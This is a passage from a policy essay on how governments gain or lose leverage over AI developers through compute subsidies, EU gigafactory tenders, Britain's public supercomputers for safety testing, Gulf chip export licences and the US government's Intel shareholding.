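IFP wanted to keep the basic bargain in Biden's order but offer companies more help and require more of them. In its "special compute zones", the government would help companies build clusters of at least five gigawatts. It would help finance power plants, speed up permits, and use the Defense Production Act to give these projects priority for turbines and transformers. In return, companies would have to protect their models from the most sophisticated foreign hackers.

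The argument is that strong security costs money and slows research, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind its competitors. If every company that wants quick access to electricity has to adopt it, none of them falls behind the others by doing so.

IFP considered easier and faster access to energy the most valuable thing the government could offer. The price of electricity matters much less, because it is only about 5% of the annual cost of building the data centre and filling it with chips. Delay is expensive, however. Epoch AI puts the cost of computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt. Spread over four years, that comes to $37.5 billion a year for a five-gigawatt cluster. Its owner presumably expects to earn more than that, so getting permits a year early could be worth accepting a demanding security programme.

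This is a plausible way to prevent theft, but a model that nobody can steal may still behave dangerously, or its owner may release it too soon. Security is also easy to ask for, because companies already have some interest in protecting their models. IFP listed seven existing standards that companies should meet and conceded that these would not stop the most capable attackers. It therefore wanted intelligence and defence agencies to advise on threats, test the sites and help screen staff.

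The plan would also reduce accountability. IFP suggested using secrecy rules to keep some environmental reviews from the public, partly because this would make it harder for opponents to sue. The Atomic Energy Commission also withheld awkward documents from critics who were sometimes right.

IFP had asked the Trump administration for a new order that would speed up permits, allow natural gas and strengthen the security requirements. The July order sped up permits and allowed natural gas but dropped the security requirements. Whether or not IFP influenced it, the order shows how easily a president can keep the benefits of such a deal and drop its conditions.

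### Public-benefit conditions

In *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, the AI Now Institute asks Congress to set the terms, which would make them much harder to revoke. The institute would rather ban data centres on federal land. Failing that, it would allow only publicly owned ones that serve public research, run on renewable energy at all hours and go through state and local approval where they use local resources.

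It has related conditions for companies that receive federal money or other support. On top of the automatic clawbacks, repeat offenders would have to repay their support with interest and could get no more. Regulators would treat a parent company and all its subsidiaries as one firm, so the parent could not escape a penalty by moving a project into a new company. Before opening a data centre, a company would have to disclose everyone involved, including the operator and end users, which would supply some of the information that satellite images cannot.

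If Congress extended these conditions to model safety, an independent evaluator's report could trigger a clawback just as an audited electricity bill would.

The main weakness is that few frontier developers would accept the deal. The conditions rule out gas and nuclear power and cap executives' pay at $5 million until Congress passes stronger rules. A company with plenty of capital could build on private land without federal support. The institute might be content with that, since it wants to cut subsidies to the industry. But the government would gain little leverage over the companies whose models are most likely to be dangerous.

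### An allied project with separate regulation

In September 2024 Haydn Belfield, a lead author on the Sastry paper, proposed regulating every frontier developer and building a public project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would have developers first give notice of training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually request permission. Auditors would check how data centres use their chips, for example by sending puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean the chip is busy with an unreported training run. In the final stage, regulators would decide whether a high-risk model can go on the market. A company that refused to take part couldn't build up a large stock of the newest chips.

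Meanwhile, the United States, its allies and leading AI companies would pay for a shared cluster and train a frontier model on it. They would start with a pilot and build a larger cluster only if the pilot succeeded. Later, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively. Private developers could then join the partnership, build on its models or train their own smaller ones.

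Belfield ranked this partnership against a purely private project and a national one on seven properties. The partnership came first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. It came second to the national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and Belfield acknowledges that the field has no consensus on the question.

The great advantage of this design is that the safety rules would apply whether or not a company wanted public support. Two features are less reassuring. An international agency would oversee the partnership, but it would also have to promote AI research and share the benefits, a mix of duties uncomfortably close to the Atomic Energy Commission's. And the government would use the supply of chips both to punish unsafe companies and to draw companies into its own project, so it might be tempted to apply the safety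 rules more strictly to those that stayed out.

The design was also supposed to build on reporting duties that already existed. Four months after Belfield wrote, the federal government had revoked them.

### One project or several

The most serious objection to the partnership is that it would concentrate power. Belfield accepts that it might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. Every later model might then inherit the same mistakes, and a government that controlled the only project could use it against its political opponents.

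Belfield replies that rising costs have already left the frontier to a handful of very large companies and their partners, so the realistic alternatives to a partnership are projects run by such companies or by a single government. In Belfield's view, a partnership would be harder to abuse than a national project because several governments and companies would have to know what it was doing. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, drew on an account that its leaders hid from the vice president and Congress. Belfield also wants oversight by Congress and the courts, and protection for whistleblowers.

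The reply's argument about allies is not very convincing. Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions, with allies consulted and free to leave. But the paper also describes a rival project without the United States as very much a second-best option for them. If allies have no good alternative, their threat to leave will not restrain Washington much.

The effect on accidents is harder to judge. Suppose that four independent projects each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance that at least one of them does so is

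1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.19.

A single project would be safer as long as its risk stayed below 19%, which it might well do because the project would have less reason to rush. But it would have no competitors who could expose its mistakes, and its regulator would be much weaker. A regulator that stops one of four projects leaves three running, whereas stopping the only project would halt the government's own programme and any defence and scientific work that had come to rely on it. That would bring *D*, what the state loses by acting, close to its maximum.

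## 2021–2026: public AI computing in Europe, Britain and the Gulf

Nobody has built the allied project that Belfield proposed. The European Union is instead offering to buy time in privately owned data centres. Britain owns supercomputers and gives priority access to the institute that tests frontier models. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have set up national AI companies, which depend on American licences for their chips.

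### Gaia-X and the problem of open membership

In 2020 the French and German economy ministers backed Gaia-X, an association meant to make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies. It had 22 founding members, 11 from each country. Gaia-X wrote common rules and labels so that customers could compare cloud services and move their data between them. It is a borderline case of a compute consortium because it did not build data centres.

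Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Huawei and Alibaba soon joined Gaia-X. It reserved its board seats for European organisations, but any member could send engineers to the working groups that drafted the technical rules, and the biggest companies could spare the most people. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in November 2021, complaining that the large foreign firms were weakening the project.

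Scaleway competed with those firms, so it had its own reasons to object. The rules also don't look like a clear win for the Americans, since Gaia-X reserved its highest label for providers headquartered in Europe. But delay helps incumbents about as much as favourable rules do, and Gaia-X never produced a serious rival to the big American clouds. This falls short of capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense, but it suggests that rules on board membership give little protection if the real work happens elsewhere.

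### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU and more than thirty countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Since late 2024 it has chosen 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres with staff who help companies use them. Public bodies own the machines, and researchers and start-ups can apply for free time. The most powerful machine is JUPITER in Germany, with computing capacity equal to about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

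A gigafactory should be at least three times as large. The Council of the EU estimated that each would cost €3–5 billion and concluded that projects of this size needed a "more industrial and market-driven approach". In January 2026 the Council amended EuroHPC's founding law to allow gigafactories. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) identifies two safeguards in the amendment: a majority-ownership rule for the consortia and a ban on "high-risk vendors" in their supply chains.

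The call for bids followed in July. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for seven projects in two sizes, each built in two phases.

| | Medium sites (four) | Large sites (three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in first phase, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing in second phase | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
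| Firm EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible later EU money per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Participating countries must at least match the EU's funding for gigafactories. The name overstates the sites' size, because the minimum capacity for a large one is about a seventh of what Anthropic and Amazon already have at New Carlisle. European companies may find these sites very useful, but the leading American developers could easily do without them.

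### Buying time instead of shares

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the new law let the EU either help pay for the equipment or promise to buy computing time. The tender used the second option. A consortium pays for the site, and public buyers pay for a share of its computing time over five years, starting only when it is ready to operate.

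The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of what a consortium spends on computing infrastructure. A large site would therefore have to spend about €5.9 billion on that infrastructure to qualify for the full €1 billion. That is more than EuroHPC's minimum estimate of €4–5 billion for an entire gigafactory, so some sites may get much less than €1 billion.

From the point of view of leverage, this is better designed than a grant. The government has not yet paid most of the money, so it can still withhold it. The second phase also gives it another chance to bargain, since the later money depends on the consortium having met its obligations. (It depends on the EU's next long-term budget too.)

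If the public buyers withdrew, the consortium would lose less than the full value of their contracts, because it could sell the same hours to somebody else. A large site's firm public income would be €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. If another customer would pay €60 million a year for those hours, the threat to withdraw would put only €20 million a year at risk. The full €80 million would be at risk only if nobody else wanted the time, and officials would then hesitate to withdraw, because doing so might bankrupt a project that the EU has presented as a centrepiece of its technology policy.

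### Who may bid, and who may use the machines

Each consortium needs a lead company that EU entities or citizens effectively control. EuroHPC defines control broadly to include majority ownership, vetoes, board seats, and commercial or financial ties strong enough to confer control. Companies from other wealthy democracies can still join as partners.

American cloud companies can also take part as "anchor customers" that rent large blocks of capacity. They may run those blocks independently, outside the tender's general rules on sovereignty. Open Future objects that the firms with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable will probably include those whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. In a letter written before the call opened, EAIF (2026) had asked the EU to reserve capacity for European users and to require approval for any exceptions.

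The final terms provide partial oversight. A site must screen its users, including the end users of capacity rented by an American cloud company. A Public Governance Body must approve in advance any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security. It also monitors what kinds of users a site has and must authorise major changes in ownership or purpose. These terms give overseers information about a site's users, which satellite images seldom reveal.

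The ownership rules may also not catch a case where one American company provides most of a site's income, which could give it a great deal of influence without owning anything. EuroHPC could treat that as a commercial tie that confers control, but it would then have to disqualify a project for relying on the kind of customer the tender invites. Bidders must explain how they will bring in a wider range of customers over time, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

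### What the tender asks about AI safety

A gigafactory project must comply with the EU's AI Act throughout its contract, so a breach could put public payments at risk as well as lead to a fine. Compliance counts towards a bid's score for concept and technical quality, which also covers data protection and physical security and is worth at most eight points.

EuroHPC's screening rules add little to the safety oversight the law already requires. The EU AI Act places its duties for frontier models on the company that develops the model, and an operator that rents out chips has usually not developed one. The screening rules cover who the customer is and whether a foreign government could get at the data, so a reputable European start-up could pass them and then train a dangerous model.

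Such a model is well within reach of the planned machines. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If 100,000 of them run at 40% of their peak speed, the time needed is

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds,

or just under three days. At a medium site in its first phase it would take about twelve.

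The Act already requires the developer to notify the European Commission when it crosses this threshold. The site's operator could provide an independent check, because it has to measure each customer's use for billing. A clause requiring operators to report very large jobs would cost them almost nothing. The Public Governance Body could perhaps suggest a similar clause, since it can propose further measures on user access.

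### Whether the AI Office has a say

The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and, since August 2026, impose fines. These powers apply whether or not the developer uses public computing.

The AI Office has no formal vote on the gigafactories. EuroHPC evaluates the bids with help from independent experts, its governing board makes the awards, and the Public Governance Body oversees the finished sites. The AI Office is still close to these decisions because it belongs to DG Connect, the Commission's digital department, which represents the EU on EuroHPC's board and has promoted the gigafactories from the start.

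That arrangement only partly resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's double role. The AI Office enforces a statute that DG Connect cannot rewrite, the companies the AI Office mainly deals with do not own the gigafactories, and none of the sites exists yet. The risk will be greater if a European developer trains its best model on a machine that the European Commission has spent years promoting, and the AI Office then has to decide whether to take that model off the market.

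### Late 2026: waiting for bids

When the EU asked for informal expressions of interest in AI gigafactories in 2025, it got 76. *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, October 2026) reported that the Commission had since moved the deadline for firm bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none. The original deadline was still three weeks away, and companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids doesn't prove that industry had lost interest.

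Difficulty committing public money seems to have contributed to the delays. EAIF had warned in March that countries would struggle to promise large sums at short notice. On 5 November the organisers postponed the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes this to national budget procedures. Bids for the large sites remained due on 3 December. Winners will have up to 18 months after signing to get their first phase running, which means much of this computing capacity may not be available before late 2028.

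The EU is badly placed to add demands because it keeps extending its deadline, even though it has signed nothing yet and should have the most leverage now. The US Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position when few utilities wanted reactors.

Europe also depends on American chips. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* describes letters of intent that the Commission signed with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the winning bidders. The tender encourages European chips in the second phase but does not require them.

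### Britain's machines for its own testers

Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, cost the British government £225 million to build, plus £75 million for five years of running costs, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. It has 5,280 Nvidia chips in twelve cabinets. Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, form the core of the AI Research Resource, which the government runs for researchers and companies.

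In 2023 the UK government announced that its AI safety testers, the Frontier AI Taskforce, would have priority access to both computers, one of which had not yet been built. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in 2025. It now has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. The second figure is the value of machines that the institute shares with many other users, and it includes a national supercomputer programme that is still under way, so it should not be added to the institute's budget.

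The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that a government body should have its own capacity because developers test their own models to no common standard, and some national-security tests need secret knowledge that only governments have. A tester with its own machine can also run experiments that a developer might not welcome, such as retraining a model whose weights are public to see whether its safeguards survive, and can repeat them as often as it likes. The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) confirms that the institute uses Isambard-AI to study the risks of advanced systems.

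Testing takes far less computing than training. Producing a token with DeepSeek's V3, for example, takes roughly two operations for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses. Ten billion tokens of test answers would therefore need about

2 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>10</sup> = 7.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

Even at a tenth of its peak speed, Isambard-AI could do that in about 25 minutes. Experiments that retrain a model take much longer, as do tests that let a model work on one problem for hours. Still, a machine can be large enough to examine frontier models even if it is far too small to compete in building them.

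The developers of the most capable AI models keep the weights on their own servers, so Britain's AI Security Institute can test these models only if the companies agree. It has tested several before release, beginning with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The institute is not a regulator and cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. The Isambard-AI supercomputer increases its capacity to test models but gives it none of these powers.

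### Other users of the same machine

Safety researchers share Isambard-AI with companies that the government wants to succeed. Sovereign AI, a £500 million state fund, invests in British start-ups, and each can receive up to a million chip-hours on the machine, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is equivalent to about eight days' use of the whole computer. Sovereign AI carries out due diligence and expects the companies to obey all applicable laws, including copyright law, but its terms do not include a safety evaluation by the institute.

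The lack of an evaluation clause does not matter much yet. A million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed comes to about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3's main training run and about a seventieth of the usual American reporting threshold. A clause would be easy to add now, while the awards are small and the recipients need them. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* plans up to £2 billion of investment in computing, so later awards could be much bigger.

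Public ownership also means the institute doesn't have to rent computing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, each of which is either a developer it tests or a major investor in one. Its computing comes instead from hardware makers such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Nvidia, Dell and Intel, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) added AMD to the list of partners in August. None of these companies mainly develops frontier models.

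### Agreements with the firms it tests

The British government has also signed agreements, none of them legally binding, with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind in December. The OpenAI agreement covers possible investment in British data centres, the use of OpenAI's models in public services, and closer sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute.

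The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology negotiates these agreements, funds Isambard-AI and houses the institute. A harsh test report on a company's model could therefore embarrass a minister who is asking that company to build a data centre. Mehta's point about access also applies, because a company that dislikes a report could offer less access to its next model without breaking any promise.

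There is no good evidence that Britain's agreements with AI developers have weakened safety oversight, and they may strengthen it. A company that wants government contracts has a reason to stay on good terms with the government's testers. Britain could make that reason much stronger, since it controls permits, grid connections and public contracts that the developers want, but so far it has not made any of them depend on a test result. The agreements cover both investment and safety testing without making either a condition of the other.

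### Stargate UAE and Humain

The UAE and Saudi Arabia began with plenty of money and energy but no chips of their own. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes the deals President Trump announced there in May 2025. The UAE plans a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi deal included more than $80 billion of investment agreed between companies.

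Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt part of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs Humain, a Saudi company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In both countries, the people who would have to oversee the data centres have very close ties to their owners.

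Gulf state-backed companies also invest in the developers. MGX, which has the same chairman as G42, has bought shares in OpenAI. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in early 2026 and plans to build a data centre for it. The Gulf governments therefore provide data centres to frontier developers while also being their customers and part-owners.

### What the chip licences require

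Because the chips are American technology, exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May and now decides case by case. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so each company's allowance roughly equals the computing power of a full-sized European gigafactory.

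The department attached what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements to the Gulf licences. It has not published them in full, and American law keeps most information about individual export licences confidential. The closest public guide is a 2024 programme under which the department can approve foreign data centres in advance. Applicants must disclose their owners and customers, explain how they protect the site and its network, report regularly on their chips, and admit American inspectors. The host government must also give assurances. The requirements for the Gulf licences may be stricter or looser.

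All of these requirements aim to prevent diversion, in which chips, or remote access to them, reach China or another adversary. Egan's proposals, which have the same emphasis, would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, deny China access to allied computing, and attach safeguards to Gulf projects so that neither country overtakes the American lead. In July 2025, the security measures for the May deals were still under negotiation.

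No known licence term requires anyone to test a model trained or run in the Gulf, or to withhold it if it fails. The closest equivalent is a private assurance agreement that Microsoft and G42 signed in 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The companies developed it with both governments, and it covers responsible AI as well as security. Its text is not public, and Microsoft would have to enforce it against a company it partly owns.

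The Commerce Department could go further without a new agency, because it both issues the licences and contains CAISI. It could require companies to submit any large model trained on licensed chips to CAISI before release. This would add little to the testing OpenAI already accepts, but G42 and Humain also develop models and have no similar history of American evaluation.

### How strong the American hold is

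A chip licence is probably the most powerful form of state backing in the table at the start of this subject. Nobody but the United States can supply comparable chips in such quantities, and buyers need new ones every few years, so it can repeatedly threaten to withhold approval. It reportedly delayed the first approvals for the UAE until the Emirates had settled their promised investments in America. Washington used its leverage there for something other than safety, as it did when it got cheap freight rates from the railways.

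Washington's hold also weakens over time, because refusal becomes harder as Gulf money pays for American data centres and American firms move their customers' work to Abu Dhabi. Egan notes that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so after two years a country could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the chips. A limit on the number of chips only delays a site's ability to train a dangerous model, whereas a duty to test models would still apply once the site could train one.

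### Equipping the overseer or financing the overseen

| | Who owns the machines | What the public side gets | What the terms mainly guard against | Link to model testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Private consortia under EU-controlled leaders | Computing time | Foreign control and access to data | The AI Act applies separately |
| Britain's AI Research Resource | The public sector | Computing for research, start-ups and safety testing | Misuse of public resources | Priority access for the AI Security Institute |
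| Gulf data centres | G42, Humain and their partners | Revenue, influence and local AI capacity | Diversion of chips to China | None known |

Financing a developer makes a government dependent on it in a way that paying for a tester's computing doesn't. Britain can publish a damaging report on a model without losing a loan, a shareholding or the use of Isambard-AI. If it held shares in the developer, the report would cost it money. The distinction isn't perfect, because Isambard-AI serves start-ups as well as testers, and the computing hours the EU buys could serve regulators as well as companies.

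The EU could reserve some gigafactory computing time for the AI Office to use in oversight. In the first phase, the EU and participating countries together plan to spend at least €2 billion on gigafactory time. One per cent of €2 billion, or €20 million, would buy ten million chip-hours at an assumed price of €2 each, which is ten times the largest award to a British start-up. The plan divides the hours by type of service and reserves none for the AI Office.

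Britain's AI Security Institute has a large computer and skilled staff but must ask developers for their models. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and order it off the market, but it has no comparable right to use a public computer. Such a computer would help its evaluators most when a developer disputed their findings, because they could repeat the tests on hardware that the developer did not control.

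## 2022–2026: from subsidy conditions to government shareholdings

While Britain and the EU mostly bought or built computing, the United States put its biggest subsidy into the factories that make chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for these factories, with detailed conditions attached. In 2025 the Trump administration released Intel, the largest recipient, from most of its conditions and took shares in the company. By the summer of 2026 officials were discussing government shareholdings in AI developers.

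### The conditions on chip subsidies

None of the CHIPS Act's conditions concerned AI safety, but they show how a government can keep influence over companies after promising them money. The Commerce Department paid awards in stages, and a company collected each part only after spending its own money and reaching a milestone, such as finishing a building or starting production. A company awarded more than $150 million also had to share with the government any cash flow well above its own forecast, up to 75% of the award.

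For ten years, recipients could not materially expand their chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, although the limits were looser for older kinds of chips. They also could not do joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign entities, or license it to them. If a company broke these rules, the department could reclaim the whole award.

Intel won an award of up to $7.865 billion in November 2024. By August 2025 it had received $2.2 billion, so the department could still withhold about 72% of the money. But withholding it would have hurt the programme's aim, because the government had few alternatives to Intel, which described itself as the only company both developing and making the most advanced processors in the United States.

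### Natcast

The act also required the Commerce Department to set up a national chip research centre run by a public-private consortium. In 2023 a committee appointed by the department chose the board of Natcast, a new non-profit that became the centre's operator. Like SEMATECH, Natcast had member companies, but government officials started Natcast, while chipmakers had started SEMATECH.

That difference gave its opponents a legal argument. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency needs specific permission from Congress to create a corporation that acts for it. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Natcast that the Justice Department considered its creation unlawful. He said Commerce would take back the $7.4 billion the Biden administration had intended for Natcast, which he called a slush fund for that administration's friends. Commerce took over the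 centre's work, and Natcast laid off most of its staff.

The legal case was not one-sided, because Congress had asked for a consortium and somebody had to create one. The case also rested on the executive branch's own opinion, not a court ruling. But the complaint about accountability had some force, since outsiders had little say over an organisation that expected to spend billions of dollars and whose board a government-appointed committee had picked.

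Natcast was supposed to be independent so that its research plans would not change with each election. But it had one main funder and no charter from Congress, so a new secretary could effectively close it with a letter. A non-profit set up in the same way to test AI models would be just as easy to close.

### How the government got its Intel shares

In early August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump on August 11. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) cites court documents reported by WIRED showing that David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusing would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes record that the directors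 did not find the economic terms attractive. The board approved the deal two days later.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its notice to the securities regulator, sets out the terms. The government would pay Intel $8.87 billion, made up of the remaining $5.695 billion of its CHIPS grant and $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. In return, the government would receive up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. It was getting these shares for money it had already promised Intel.

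The Commerce Department must vote for the nominees and proposals of Intel's board, and against anything the board does not recommend. It can vote freely only in narrow cases, such as a proposal that would breach the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. Intel (2025) announced that the government would get no board seat and no governance or information rights. The department could not sell any shares for a year, and after that only through offerings to many investors.

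The agreement does include one strong condition. If Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years, a warrant lets the government buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. At the early November 2026 price of about $55 a share, the warrant would be worth $8.4 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. The penalty grows with the company's value, and the government can impose it without having to reclaim any money. The government could attach a similar warrant to a safety duty, such as giving testers access to a model before release, although it would then profit if the company broke that duty.

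Another term gives officials a strange incentive to withhold the Secure Enclave payments. If those payments stop for any reason, the government still gets half of the shares it has not yet paid for. For each unpaid share worth *P* dollars, the government gains *P* − 20 if it pays the $20 price and an average of *P*/2 if it doesn't. It would make more money by not paying whenever the share price is below $40.

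### Which conditions survived

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 lists what the two sides changed in the original grant agreement.

| Subject | Before August 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of payments | As projects reached milestones | $5.695 billion at once |
| Profits | Government shares unusually high cash flow from each project | Government gains or loses with the share price |
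| Workforce | Duties written into the agreement | Only what the law requires |
| Chipmaking in China and similar countries | Restricted | Restricted |
| Joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Restricted | Restricted |
| Dividends and buybacks with CHIPS money | Banned | Banned |
| Recovery of money | Possible for a range of breaches | Possible for breaches of the remaining duties |

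Intel had announced the end of the clawback on the $2.2 billion it had already received, which would make the capital permanent. According to the later, more precise filing, the department can still seek repayment if Intel breaks one of the surviving rules. Congress had written most of these rules into the act itself. Officials had added most of the rules that were dropped, so later officials could remove them without a vote in Congress.

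A September 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), complained that Trump had given Intel billions with "no meaningful strings attached". The government kept some conditions, but the letter was right that it had given up most of its power to make Intel build particular factories. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, the full value of the award, so it could argue that it had earned the money.

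### Did the state gain control?

The government has done well financially. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the government's shares at $61 billion on June 22, 2026, and at $24 billion in early November. Even the lower figure is about $15 billion more than the agreed payments. The old profit-sharing rule would have brought in at most 75% of the award, or $5.9 billion.

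The government gave up formal control, however, and after the August payment the only money in the deal that it could still withhold was for Secure Enclave. Government ownership can be more active than this. Intel's agreement includes neither a board appointment nor a "golden share" with a veto over some company decisions, but the administration demanded both when Nippon Steel took over U.S. Steel in 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

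The government may still have informal influence. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that Tan called Lutnick before Intel announced a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, and that Lutnick approved of the idea. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a chief executive would often consult a large shareholder before such a sale. But Lutnick's department also handles chip subsidies and export licences, so his approval mattered more than the government's votes as a shareholder. A secretary could use that influence to help a safety regulator, but it leaves no public record, and companies can use the same phone calls to lobby the department.

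The court documents also show that the government had a great deal of leverage over Intel before the deal. It withheld money Intel was counting on, let the company fear something worse, and used that leverage to get shares. A law fixing what officials could ask for in return for a grant would have protected Intel and kept the public's conditions in place.

The public knows about the pressure because an Intel shareholder sued. Richard Paisner, in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), named Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department as defendants, arguing that the acquisition was illegal and that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment. The department moved the case from Delaware's Chancery Court to a federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake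 to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A judge is due to hear it on December 10, 2026. Intel had warned investors in a filing that any branch of government might later find the deal unauthorised.

### Proposals for shares in AI developers

After the Intel deal, Trump said he hoped to make many more like it. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported in June 2026 that officials had held early talks with AI companies about giving the government some of their shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. On June 5, Trump spoke of making the public a partner in AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

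Trump's advisers disagreed about who should hold the shares. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Lutnick wanted a type of sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the new savings accounts for children. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the government holding shares at all. One lobbyist doubted that any AI company, even those that had praised the idea, would make a real effort to bring it about.

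On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares. The offer was part of a plan in which every leading American AI company would put 5% into a common public fund, like the Alaska fund that pays residents a dividend from oil money. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) noted that the plan would probably need an act of Congress. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

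Senator Bernie Sanders wanted ten times as much. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office describes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one member would be an expert in AI safety, and the fund could not bail out AI companies. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, which would probably reach well beyond the frontier developers.

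Sanders had no official cosponsors when he released the bill, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

Anthropic has supported versions of the idea in principle without offering its own shares. A policy framework it published in June mentioned sovereign wealth funds and savings accounts that would give citizens capital. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), citing a Reuters source, reported that the company had not discussed a government shareholding with the White House.

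None of these proposals appears to have led to a government shareholding in a frontier developer by early December 2026, so the arguments about them remain untested, although the Intel deal provides some evidence.

### What a 5% stake would mean for a safety decision

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a campaign group, told NOTUS that officials might hesitate to impose or enforce safety rules if doing so would reduce the value of the public's investment.

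OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Suppose that the government owns 5% and then orders the company to hold back a model, which cuts the company's value by 10%. The stake and the public's paper loss would be

0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

0.10 × $42.6 billion = $4.26 billion.

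In the earlier illustration, the state valued enforcing a condition at up to $4 billion, so a loss of this size would make its threat worthless. But that range was invented, and a government that feared a disaster would presumably value enforcement much more. If the model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, holding it back would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, more than twice the loss on the shares.

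The loss is also small by federal standards, at about $12 per American. The government's Intel shares lost $37 billion on paper between June and November 2026, nearly nine times the first loss.

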